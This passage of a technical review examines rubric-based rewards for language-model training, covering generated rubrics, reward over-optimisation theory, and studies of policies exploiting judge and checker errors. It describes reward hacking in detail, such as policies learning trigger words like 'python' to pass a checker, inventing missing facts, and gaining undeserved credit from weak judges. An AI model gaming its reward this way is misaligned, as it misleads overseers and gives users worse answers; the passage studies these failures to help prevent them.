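Both teams then used their judges to label pairs for DPO, starting from the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

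| Source of labels | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| OpenRubrics | 79.5 | 83.0 | 52.9 | 47.0 | 41.3 |
| Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 83.7 | 57.8 | 47.1 | 42.5 |

The gains on AlpacaEval are large before the correction for length, which removes more than half of each. These rubrics improved the policy, but they also seem to have made its answers longer. In medicine, OpenRubrics had a small effect. DPO with its labels raised the HealthBench score from 21.6 to 23.8, while labels from two other reward models raised it to 22.5 and 22.7.

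Xu and colleagues also trained the policy with GRPO, using their judge's comparisons as the reward. The policy's average score over several instruction-following and chat measures rose from 46.8 to 55.4. It reached 52.3 when the reward came from RM-R1, a judge that reasons without a separate rubric writer.

### C2: learning to reject a bad rubric

A judge that always follows its rubric can be less accurate with a bad rubric than with none. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, tested this on 300 hard pairs in which the worse response is the more polished. Without a rubric, a judge built on Qwen3-8B picked the better response 61.0% of the time. Rubrics that GPT-5 had rated as good raised this to 74.7%, and rubrics it had rated as poor lowered it to 49.3%. Part of the difference between good and poor rubrics comes from the rating method, because GPT-5 rated them partly on how well they separated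 the chosen response from the rejected one. A rubric picked at random made little difference to accuracy.

C2 trains on both kinds. For each pair, a base model writes 16 rubrics after seeing the prompt and both responses, but not the label. The researchers then measure how each rubric changes the judge's margin:

$$m = \log p(\text{labelled winner}) - \log p(\text{other response})$$

Suppose the judge gives the labelled winner a 40% chance without a rubric, a margin of −0.41. A rubric that raises the chance to 55% has a margin of 0.20 and counts as helpful. One that lowers the chance to 30% has a margin of −0.85 and counts as misleading. A rubric that raises the chance only to 45% counts as neither, because the judge would still choose wrongly.

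DPO trains the rubric writer to prefer the most helpful rubric for each pair of responses over the most misleading one. GRPO trains the judge, rewarding it for using the right format, picking the labelled winner and recognising whether the rubric is helpful or misleading. In use, if the judge classifies a rubric as misleading, the system discards it and has the judge choose without one.

The method needs only 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. On four preference benchmarks, it raised the average accuracy of a Qwen3-8B judge from 74.7% to 78.5%, and that of a weaker judge, Tulu3-8B, from 55.0% to 58.3%. The four benchmarks differ from the ten that OpenRubrics and Rubric-ARM used, so these figures can't be used to rank C2 against them. Kawabata and Sugawara write in the abstract that C2 lets an 8-billion-parameter judge match one that receives rubrics from a model four times its size. That holds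 for Qwen3-8B but not for Tulu3-8B, which reached 70.4% with the larger model's rubrics and only 58.3% with C2.

Learning to recognise bad rubrics protected the judge from them. When the researchers changed the mix from nine good rubrics for every poor one to nine poor ones for every good one, the ordinary Qwen3-8B judge fell from 73% to 52%, but the C2 judge fell only from 76% to 70%. Policies also did better when C2, rather than the ordinary judge, labelled their DPO pairs. The length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 19.0 to 25.0 for Tulu3-8B and from 38.2 to 40.9 for Qwen3-8B. C2 used about two and a half times as many tokens per judgment as the ordinary judge.

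### Do generated rubrics capture what people value?

The benchmarks above test whether a judge agrees with a label, but not whether its rubric resembles one a person would write. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from *Chasing the Tail*, contains 1,147 preference pairs and a human-written rubric for each prompt. Two annotators wrote criteria separately, without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists and kept the criteria they agreed on. Most rubrics have four to six items.

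The researchers then gave each judge no rubric, a rubric it had written itself or the human rubric. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of four of the seven judges. The last two columns compare the human rubric with the judge's own.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 | 57% |
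| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 | 47% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 | 52% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 | 37% |

The "27% gap" in the abbreviated result is therefore a gap of about 27 percentage points. All seven judges gained between 22 and 28 points when a human rubric replaced their own.

The number of criteria doesn't explain the gap. Gemini-3-Flash was right 75.4% of the time with only two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric, compared with 58.0% with a complete rubric of its own. Sampling more generated rubrics did not help, and GPT-4o-mini became slightly less accurate as the number of rubrics rose from 4 to 32.

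The generated rubrics mostly test different things from the human ones. Five methods for writing them recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they wrote matched no human criterion. The paper calls these unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh, because a criterion can be reasonable even if two annotators didn't list it. The missing criteria are a more serious problem. For example, one user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year". The human rubric requires the response to ask for the missing interest rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic instead, so a response that invents a rate of 3% scores higher than one that asks for the rate.

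Safety had some of the largest gaps. DeepSeek-v3.2 judged 31.3% of the safety pairs correctly with its own rubrics and 95.0% with the human rubrics, which state when a response should be a refusal.

These gaps would be smaller on ordinary pairs, because Zhang and colleagues kept only difficult ones. A pair qualified if the prompt had several requirements, stated or implied; if the worse response was at least 50% longer than the better one, better formatted, or more confident in tone; or if judge models made at least two reasoning errors when comparing the responses. This selection is why some judges without a rubric did worse than chance. RubricBench shows what generated rubrics miss when a bad response looks good, but not how often that happens in training.

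Newer methods have not closed the gap on these pairs. In October 2026, Tkachenko and colleagues tested six ways of generating rubrics on RubricBench, three of which used GPT-5.1. When they scored each response separately and ignored near-ties, the human-preferred response scored higher between 52% and 60% of the time.

### Generated rubrics in training

Generated rubrics compare much better when judged by training results. In Gunjal and colleagues' comparison, a policy trained with rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer performed slightly better than one trained with human-written rubrics.

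The experiments on DR-Rubric support the same conclusion. The researchers started from one version of Qwen3-8B and changed only the source of the rubrics. According to 机器之心, policies trained on rubrics written by GPT-5, Gemini or the policy itself outperformed the policy trained on the benchmarks' own rubrics on several of six benchmarks. GPT-5's rubrics worked best for research tasks, and the policy's own rubrics worked best on two general knowledge tests. Each round of training used only 1,000 examples.

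The benchmarks' own rubrics are not always human ones, though. Li and colleagues note that the rubrics for ResearchQA, one of the six benchmarks, come from academic surveys. The policy's own rubrics didn't improve steadily. The policy's average score was 60.8, 60.2 and 61.2 after the first, second and third rounds, and *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* reports that training becomes unstable after too many rounds.

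Tkachenko and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that generated rubrics can teach what experts value. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts with rubrics generated by their method, Rubricon, then used physicians' rubrics to score it on 500 other prompts. The trained model scored 20.5% higher than the starting model. They did not train a model on the physicians' rubrics for comparison, and the model that wrote Rubricon's rubrics had seen physicians' answers to the training prompts.

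These results are compatible with RubricBench. A policy's responses to an ordinary prompt differ in many ways, and a rubric that misses half of what matters can still rank most of them usefully. RubricBench consists of cases in which the missing half often decides which response is better. The tests also differ in that HealthBench gives most of its credit for including the right content, which generated rubrics reward well. A policy could score higher on HealthBench and still invent an interest rate when the user forgets to give one.

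### The circularity

OpenRubrics, Rubric-ARM and C2 all select rubrics by checking whether the judge picks the labelled winner. The label is both the evidence for the rubric and the check on it. A rubric can pass without being right about quality or matching the rater's reasons.

Suppose a rater skims the two carpet responses and picks B because it looks thorough, missing the false claim about hot water. A model that has to explain this choice will cite merits of B, such as the patch test and the numbered steps. The filter keeps a rubric based on those merits because it reproduces the rater's label. It discards a rubric that puts truth first as unreliable, because that rubric leads the judge to A. Every judge trained on the surviving rubric will then repeat the rater's mistake. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may reflect the biases of the models and datasets used to create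 them.

Many of those biases come from reward models rather than people. OpenRubrics used two reward models to rank its science and medical responses, one of them from the Skywork family. The Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested agreed with mistaken users 24% to 43% of the time. A rubric fitted to such rankings can include a reward model's biases as criteria that look like human values.

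The stated reasons are also partly guesswork. B is longer, better organised and more complete than A, and a criterion for any of these would predict the label, so we can't tell from the label which of them the rater cared about. These methods write a new rubric for each prompt, usually from one pair. If the criteria were the same for every prompt, thousands of pairs would help separate the explanations. Xu and colleagues describe the rubric as a latent variable, meaning that nobody observes it and the model fills it in with whatever predicts the label.

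A rubric that has no effect on the judge can also pass a filter that only checks whether the verdict was correct. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a judge without a rubric was right about 65% of the time. At that rate, about two thirds of rubrics that change nothing would pass. C2 avoids this problem by comparing the judge's margin with and without the rubric, but it still measures the margin against the label.

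A plausible but invented reason can do more harm than an obvious bias. A developer would delete the criterion "Is long" from a rubric, but would have no reason to object if the model had written "Explores the topic in depth" to explain the same preference for length.

Researchers need evidence other than preference labels to find out whether a rubric has captured more than those labels. Tkachenko and colleagues scored the same responses with generated rubrics and with experts' rubrics and compared the two rankings. For the OpenRubrics writer, which had helped its judge reach 70% accuracy on preference benchmarks, the average rank correlation with the experts was 0.12 on HealthBench and 0.07 on finance and law. For Rubricon, the figures were 0.39 and 0.52. Some of this difference is unrelated to circularity, because the OpenRubrics writer is a small model that sees only the prompt, while Rubricon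 used GPT-5.1 with example responses and reference material. Still, the OpenRubrics writer's success at predicting preferences clearly did not carry over to professional questions.

A method that doesn't use preference labels still needs something else to define quality. Rubricon uses example responses from a strong model and a weak one, and deletes a criterion if the weak model's responses meet it noticeably more often. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it assumes that the strong model is better in every respect. If the strong model is more long-winded, the method may delete a good criterion that rewards brevity.

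Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts review every generated rubric, which takes far less time than writing one from scratch. Reviewers can easily delete a bad criterion, but a missing one is harder to notice. For example, a rubric might check the arithmetic correctly but have no criterion for asking about the interest rate.

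## Why a reward can rise while quality falls

A question about savings might omit the interest rate, and its rubric might check the arithmetic but not whether the response asks for the rate. Early in training, when the policy still makes arithmetic errors, correcting them improves both the score and the answers. Once the arithmetic is right, a response that asks for the rate loses marks because it has no arithmetic to check, so training pushes the policy towards inventing a rate. The reward then rises while the answers get worse, even though the rubric and the judge have not changed.

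The general argument has three premises: the reward is imperfect, training finds responses with high scores, and higher scores are more likely to come from errors in the reward.

The first premise is almost always true. An error matters only if it changes which response scores higher. Adding 10 to every score, for example, changes nothing. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that, trivial cases aside, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. No rubric is likely to produce exactly the same ranking.

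The second premise depends on how long training runs, how strongly it optimises the reward, and whether the policy ever writes responses that the reward model scores incorrectly.

The third is the most demanding, because random errors don't satisfy it. Suppose the proxy is true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average, this much true quality:

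$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise in the reward varies as much as the quality does, quality still rises by half a point for every point of reward the policy gains. Quality can fall only if the errors get worse as scores climb, which can happen when training leads the policy to responses unlike those the reward was built on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores for length after it has stopped helping.

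### The rise and fall of the true score

Researchers had often seen over-optimisation before 2022 but had rarely measured it, because human labels cost too much. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the ground truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised against each proxy with PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

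As the policy moved away from its starting point, the true score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constant $a$ reflects the early gains, and $b$ reflects how fast the proxy's errors reduce them. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose the curve's form from data with $n$ up to 1,000, then successfully used it to predict results for $n$ up to 60,000.

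Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the policy could be optimised further before quality fell. Quality peaked at almost the same distance for a larger policy as for a smaller one, which the researchers had not expected, though they tried only two sizes. The KL penalty did no more than early stopping would have done, but the researchers thought this might depend on their settings.

This experiment treats another reward model's score as the truth, so it can't reveal mistakes that both models share. Gao and colleagues also note that the set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

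They had no clean law for the effect of more preference data. Aouad and colleagues supply one, in which the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, those 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. The exact shape is less certain than the slow growth, since plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy.

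A rubric isn't fitted to comparisons in this way, so neither law carries over directly, but the same pattern appears. When Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained on rubric rewards in *Rubric Dropout*, a stronger judge's score rose and then declined.

### Which errors do the damage

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues ask which of a proxy's errors matter most. Suppose true quality runs from 0 to 1 and the starting policy's responses are spread evenly over that range, so a response of quality 0.9 is better than 90% of what the policy would write. Suppose also that the proxy gives out the same set of scores as a perfect judge would, but gives some of them to the wrong responses.

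At the optimum of KL-penalised training, each response's probability is multiplied by $e^{u/\beta}$, where $u$ is its proxy score. Every reordering leaves the proxy scores spread evenly, so the trained policy's average proxy reward is the same whatever the errors are, and so is its distance from the starting policy. Only the true quality differs:

$$\text{expected true quality} = \int_0^1 q(u)\,w(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

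Here $q(u)$ is the true quality of a response that scores $u$, and $w(u)$ is the weight training gives that score. When $\beta$ is 0.02, a response scoring 1.0 counts about 150 times as much as one scoring 0.9, so errors at the top of the scale dominate the result.

The formula gives these values for several kinds of error. A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and a policy that moves further.

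| Proxy | Before training | $\beta$ = 0.5 | $\beta$ = 0.2 | $\beta$ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Worst tenth ranked backwards | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Top tenth ranked backwards | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Top half ranked backwards | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| All but the top tenth ranked backwards | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Worst hundredth ranked above everything else | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
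| KL divergence | 0 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 2.91 |

In every case the proxy reward follows the first row. When the proxy has the top half backwards, its reward rises from 0.81 to 0.98 between the last two columns while true quality falls from 0.63 to 0.52. The same kind of error in the worst tenth has no visible effect on true quality. A proxy that is right only about the best tenth of responses ends with a true quality of 0.97, higher than one that is wrong only about that tenth.

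Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region. "High-reward" here should be read as a high proxy score, not high true quality, because the exponential weight in their formula is on the proxy score. Misjudging bad responses is therefore harmless only if the proxy still gives them low scores. In the sixth row, the proxy gives its highest scores to the worst responses the policy can write, and their share rises from 1% of the starting policy's responses to 39% of the trained policy's at $\beta = 0.02$.

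That row also looks more like reward hacking than the reversed top tenth does. If the proxy reverses only the top tenth, true quality levels off at 0.90 as the penalty weakens, well above where it started. But in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on the weighted sum cut appropriateness to less than half the untrained model's level. By the formula above, a policy trained with a very weak penalty ends up below its starting quality only if responses of below-average quality receive the top scores.

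### Where the assumptions may fail

Quality is evenly spread partly because it is measured by each response's rank among the starting policy's responses. The researchers point out that expected quality then equals the win rate against that policy. But ranks don't show how much better one response is than another. If the best tenth of carpet answers are all about equally useful, ranking them backwards hardly harms the user, while dropping the same number of ranks elsewhere could mean advice that ruins the carpet.

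A stronger assumption is that the proxy score depends only on true quality. A real judge may score two equally good responses differently because one is longer or agrees with the user. The model also excludes ties, which rubrics produce frequently.

The theorem describes the optimum for each value of $\beta$, but not how training reaches it. If the reward ranks all but the top tenth of responses backwards, a policy that moves a moderate distance ends up worse than it started, and only one that moves much further does well. A training run might never get that far. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies how the policy changes during policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO. In these methods, how much probability a response gains depends on both its current probability and its score.

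Training can therefore get stuck on a likely, mediocre response. Suppose the policy usually answers the carpet question with "Blot it and call a cleaner", and only rarely writes something better. If the usual answer is scored fairly, the policy may keep giving it for a long time, while wrongly marking it down may speed up learning. Shang and colleagues prove that such stalls can last arbitrarily long. A weighted sum of criteria also gives credit for partly correct answers. Using programmed rewards, they show that such credit can hurt if the policy is much more likely to write partly correct answers than fully correct ones.

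They also prove that errors on very improbable responses have little effect, but this guarantee weakens as training continues. To keep the effect below a given size, the starting probability of the misjudged responses must shrink exponentially with the length of training. The result is therefore compatible with the sixth row of the table, where errors on 1% of responses do so much harm. A short run may never find a rare exploit that a long run would find. Their proofs cover a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients.

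Developers also sometimes train without a penalty, and some recent large-scale training has succeeded this way, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). How far the policy moves from its starting point then depends on the length of the run and the algorithm's other limits, and the theorem's $\beta$ has no direct counterpart.

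### Rubrics that separate excellent responses

If errors in scoring the best responses matter most, a developer should refine the rubric until it can tell excellent responses apart. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write an initial rubric for each prompt, then improved it in rounds. In each round, they scored a pool of responses with the current rubric and gave the top two to GPT-4.1, which added or rewrote criteria based on the differences it found between them.

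One prompt describes a girl with chills, double vision and pain at the inner corner of her eye, and asks for the diagnosis. Two responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro named an infected clot in a vein behind the eye, and each scored 18 out of 20. Only one said she needed an urgent scan to confirm it. The refined rubric added criteria for this and some smaller points, and the responses then scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

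The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on each kind of rubric. They also trained it on conventional reward models fitted to GPT-4.1's preferences. The "good" pairs came from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the varied pairs from 16 leading models. These are the results for medical prompts, with GPT-4.1 comparing each policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger relative of the base model:

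| Source of the reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rubrics | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Rubrics refined on one good pair | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| Rubrics refined on one excellent pair | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Rubrics refined on four excellent pairs | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Rubrics refined on four varied excellent pairs | 34.4% | 35.1% |
| Reward model, pairs from the base model | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| Reward model, pairs from the base model and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7% | 30.3% |

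GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons. Zhang and colleagues did this to isolate the effect of the refinement, but it means the win rate measures how well a rubric conveys GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench gain is better evidence of improvement because physicians wrote its criteria.

In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on rubrics refined with varied excellent pairs declined only late in training, so refinement delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it.

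The explanation for the delay is less certain. Agreement with GPT-4.1 on pairs of strong responses rose only from 40.3% with the initial rubrics to 47.9% with those refined on varied pairs. Both figures are below 50% partly because the researchers counted ties as errors. If 30% of the pairs had tied, the initial rubrics would have matched GPT-4.1 on about 58% of the rest. The figures don't separate ties from reversed preferences, so the improvement could come entirely from breaking ties.

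Accuracy also doesn't track the training results closely. The rubrics refined on four less varied pairs were slightly more accurate on strong responses, at 49.2%, than those refined on the varied pairs, but produced a weaker policy. The varied pairs seem to have helped in some way other than improving accuracy on strong responses, perhaps by covering a wider range of faults and merits.

### Are explicit criteria harder to game?

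Advocates of rubrics often say that rubrics succeed where scalar rewards, meaning single learned scores, fail. Chen and colleagues' survey of the field cites the high-reward theorem as proof. The theorem doesn't support this claim, because it makes no assumption about where the proxy's scores come from, and a weighted sum of rubric criteria is also a single number. A later chapter of the survey applies the same theorem to rubrics, as a limit on them.

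The table above provides better support. Adding Gemini's responses to the reward model's training data raised the policy's win rate but not its HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned superficial features that appeal to a language model acting as judge. Rubrics refined on excellent Gemini responses raised both measures. A reward model can learn any feature that correlates with being preferred, whereas a rubric is meant to reward only what it lists. Still, the unrefined rubrics did worse than the reward models on both measures. The long runs compared rubrics only with each other, so they don't show whether a learned score would have declined sooner.

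A normalised rubric reward also has a maximum. No response to the carpet question can score above 1, so no single error can add more than the whole rubric is worth. A learned score may have no maximum, and a few responses can receive enormous rewards. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that with such a proxy, true quality rises and then collapses even under a KL penalty, because rare outliers can dominate the updates.

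The other common argument is about the information lost when a reward compresses a complex goal into one number. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes much reward hacking to this compression and recommends explicit criteria as one remedy. Jia and colleagues add that a learned score is hard to debug. In both cases, explicit criteria help the developer, who can find the criterion that a policy is exploiting and rewrite it. In most methods, though, the policy still receives the compressed number, so exploits become easier to repair but not necessarily harder for the policy to find.

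Rubrics may make reward hacking easier in one respect, because rubrics for different prompts often share criteria such as "Is well organised". Yang and colleagues point out that once a policy finds an easy way to meet one of these, such as opening with a tidy bulleted summary, training reinforces it on every prompt that has the criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can favour worse responses if the rubric is missing criteria.

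### Ties and saturated criteria

The ceiling that protects a rubric from outliers also creates ties. Suppose two responses about a carpet stain meet all five criteria, but one also explains that blotting from the edge inwards stops the stain spreading. Both score 1, so the rubric provides no training signal favouring the better answer.

A tie does less direct harm than a reversal. If a proxy gives the top tenth of responses the same full score and ranks the rest correctly, expected true quality at $\beta = 0.02$ is 0.95, compared with 0.92 if it ranks the top tenth in reverse order. When the top half is tied or reversed instead, the figures are 0.75 and 0.52. Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group of responses with tied scores.

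Even when every response in a group deserves full marks, the judge rarely scores them all equally. The differences come from the judge's mistakes, and GRPO magnifies them. If the judge wrongly fails one of 16 such responses on one criterion, that response gets an advantage of −3.9 and the others get +0.26 each, however small the criterion's weight. Random mistakes largely cancel out, but if the judge consistently gives higher scores to a confident tone, for example, training rewards only tone. The third premise of the over-optimisation argument then holds because there are no real differences left for the rubric to score.

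Ties become more common as a policy improves. *EvoRubric* (2026) calls a criterion saturated when every response meets a positive requirement or avoids a penalised error. *RARE* (2026), which trains models to write scripts, tracked the share of initial criteria that had ever given all eight responses full credit. This share could only rise, but it rose faster later in training. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the larger policies ended up earning 95% to 98% of the available training reward, which left little room to distinguish good responses from better ones.

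Having a model write new rubrics during training doesn't necessarily help. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-8B to alternate between answering prompts and writing rubrics on a fixed schedule. They checked it on the same 100 prompts every 200 steps. Up to step 800, between 27% and 32% of groups were completely tied, and at step 1,000, 44% were. Over the second half of training, the average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0.

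To fix this, the researchers leave tied groups out of the policy's training. If the tied responses differ from one another, the method stores two of them and later rewards the rubric writer for criteria that separate them. This version beat the fixed schedule on all eight of their tests. However, it uses no outside evidence about which response is better. It ranks the two by their scores under the old rubric, or by a fixed tie-breaking rule if those scores were exactly equal. The new rubric may therefore give the two responses different rewards even when they are equally good.

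The benefit of changing rubrics during training is also small in some comparisons. In one comparison in *EvoRubric*, an evolving rubric averaged 53.19 and a static one 52.90, and the evolving rubric did worse on one of the five tests.

*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) has a safer rule for new criteria. It rewards the rubric writer only for criteria that some responses meet and others fail, and only if meeting them correlates with a correct final answer. This checks each new criterion against something outside the rubric, but it works only where someone already knows the answer, as in mathematics, so it can't be used for the wine on the carpet.

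## When the judge misapplies the rubric

One criterion in the carpet rubric is "Says to test a hidden patch". Suppose a response includes only "Take care with delicate carpets" and the judge marks the criterion as met. The rubric is sound, since a good response would mention the patch test, but the judge's error rewards the policy for advice that isn't in the response.

Judges also make the opposite mistake and fail responses that meet a criterion. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that when judges misapply rubrics, they mostly do so by passing responses that should fail. It also concludes that how much an error harms training depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can learn to cause it.

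### Random errors and learnable errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is truly right or wrong, and systematic if its probability also depends on something else, such as a word in the response. A policy can learn to trigger a systematic error, for example by writing that word, but it can't learn to trigger a random one.

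Random errors weaken the reward signal without changing its direction. For yes-or-no verdicts, the reward gain that Fan and colleagues measured equals 1 minus the sum of the wrong-pass and wrong-fail rates. If a judge wrongly passes 20% of the responses that miss a criterion and wrongly fails 10% of those that meet it, the gain is 0.7. As long as the gain is above zero, the better response still scores higher on average.

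A weaker signal mostly slows learning, but it can also lower the final result when there is a fixed training budget or a KL penalty. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

To study systematic errors, Egashira and colleagues trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answers, so the researchers could plant errors in the reward and measure their effect exactly. In one run, the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", and in another, any response containing "python". According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the policy reached 85.6% accuracy with a correct checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" checker and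 0.6% with the "python" checker.

The two words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. With "Certainly", the policy began its responses with the word and mostly went on calculating correctly. It stopped improving because nearly every response now passed, which left little to learn from. With "python", it wrote imitation code followed by an invented output, and so unlearned the arithmetic. The researchers measure this difference with the conditional advantage, which is the average true advantage of the responses that contain the trigger. Triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common at the start of training, but rare ones mostly disappeared because correct answers earned rewards without them.

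The checker's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to how good the trained policy will be. In another pair of runs, one checker accepted answers close to the right one on either side, and the other accepted them on one side only. The one-sided checker made fewer errors before training but produced a worse policy, probably because it pushed every answer in the same direction.

Wrong rejections did less harm than wrong acceptances. When the checker rejected all answers in English, almost every correct answer failed at first, but the Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

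### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

A rubric judge makes less clear-cut decisions than these checkers, and its errors arise without anyone inserting them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured the effects of such errors in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same.

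A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the reference judge. It applied the same rubrics to the same responses with the same instructions, so a gap between its scores and the training judge's comes from how the models applied the rubric. Before training, the researchers compared each training judge's verdicts with the panel's majority:

| Training judge | Subject | Agrees with panel | Wrongly credits | Wrongly rejects |
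|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

A rising training score can reflect both real improvement and undeserved credit. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues identify, every 25 training steps, the criteria that the training judge now credits but did not at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel models reject. If the new credits are worth 40 points and all three models reject credits worth 26, the rate is 65%.

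With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini, also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points, so using a more capable policy didn't prevent the problem.

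The rate could have risen even if the policy wasn't getting better at misleading the judge. The policy improves more slowly late in training, so a larger share of the new credits may come from the judge scoring borderline criteria inconsistently. The panel is likely to reject those credits.

Scores from outside the training loop show a modest decline. On HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge rose from 21.4 to 29.3 at step 200, then slipped to 27.7 by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as judge reached 31.9 and finished at 31.6. The policy trained with the weak judge stayed well above its starting point, but it lost some of its gain while its training score kept rising.

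It is unclear how far to trust the panel. The researchers compared the models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject, using a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored just over 80, about the same as the panel members, so some of the 15% to 21% of its new credits that the panel rejected may be the panel's mistakes. The responses in this comparison came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from policies trained to score well, so the comparison didn't test the panel on the responses most likely to mislead it.

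### How the judges go wrong

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 undeserved credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence on what the training judge had failed to check. The researchers grouped these sentences into three types, illustrated here with the carpet:

| Error | Share | Criterion | Response that wrongly gets credit |
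|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Says to test a hidden patch and let it dry | "Test a hidden patch." |
| Infers something the response doesn't state | 34.6% | Warns that hot water can shrink wool | "Use cold water." |
| Takes a related topic for the exact claim | 29.4% | Says to blot from the edge inwards | "Try not to spread the stain." |

Most errors of the first type occurred when a criterion required two things and the judge passed a response that had only one. The judges did this despite instructions to pass a criterion only if the response met every part. A developer could avoid many such errors by splitting compound criteria in two, though this would make the rubric longer.

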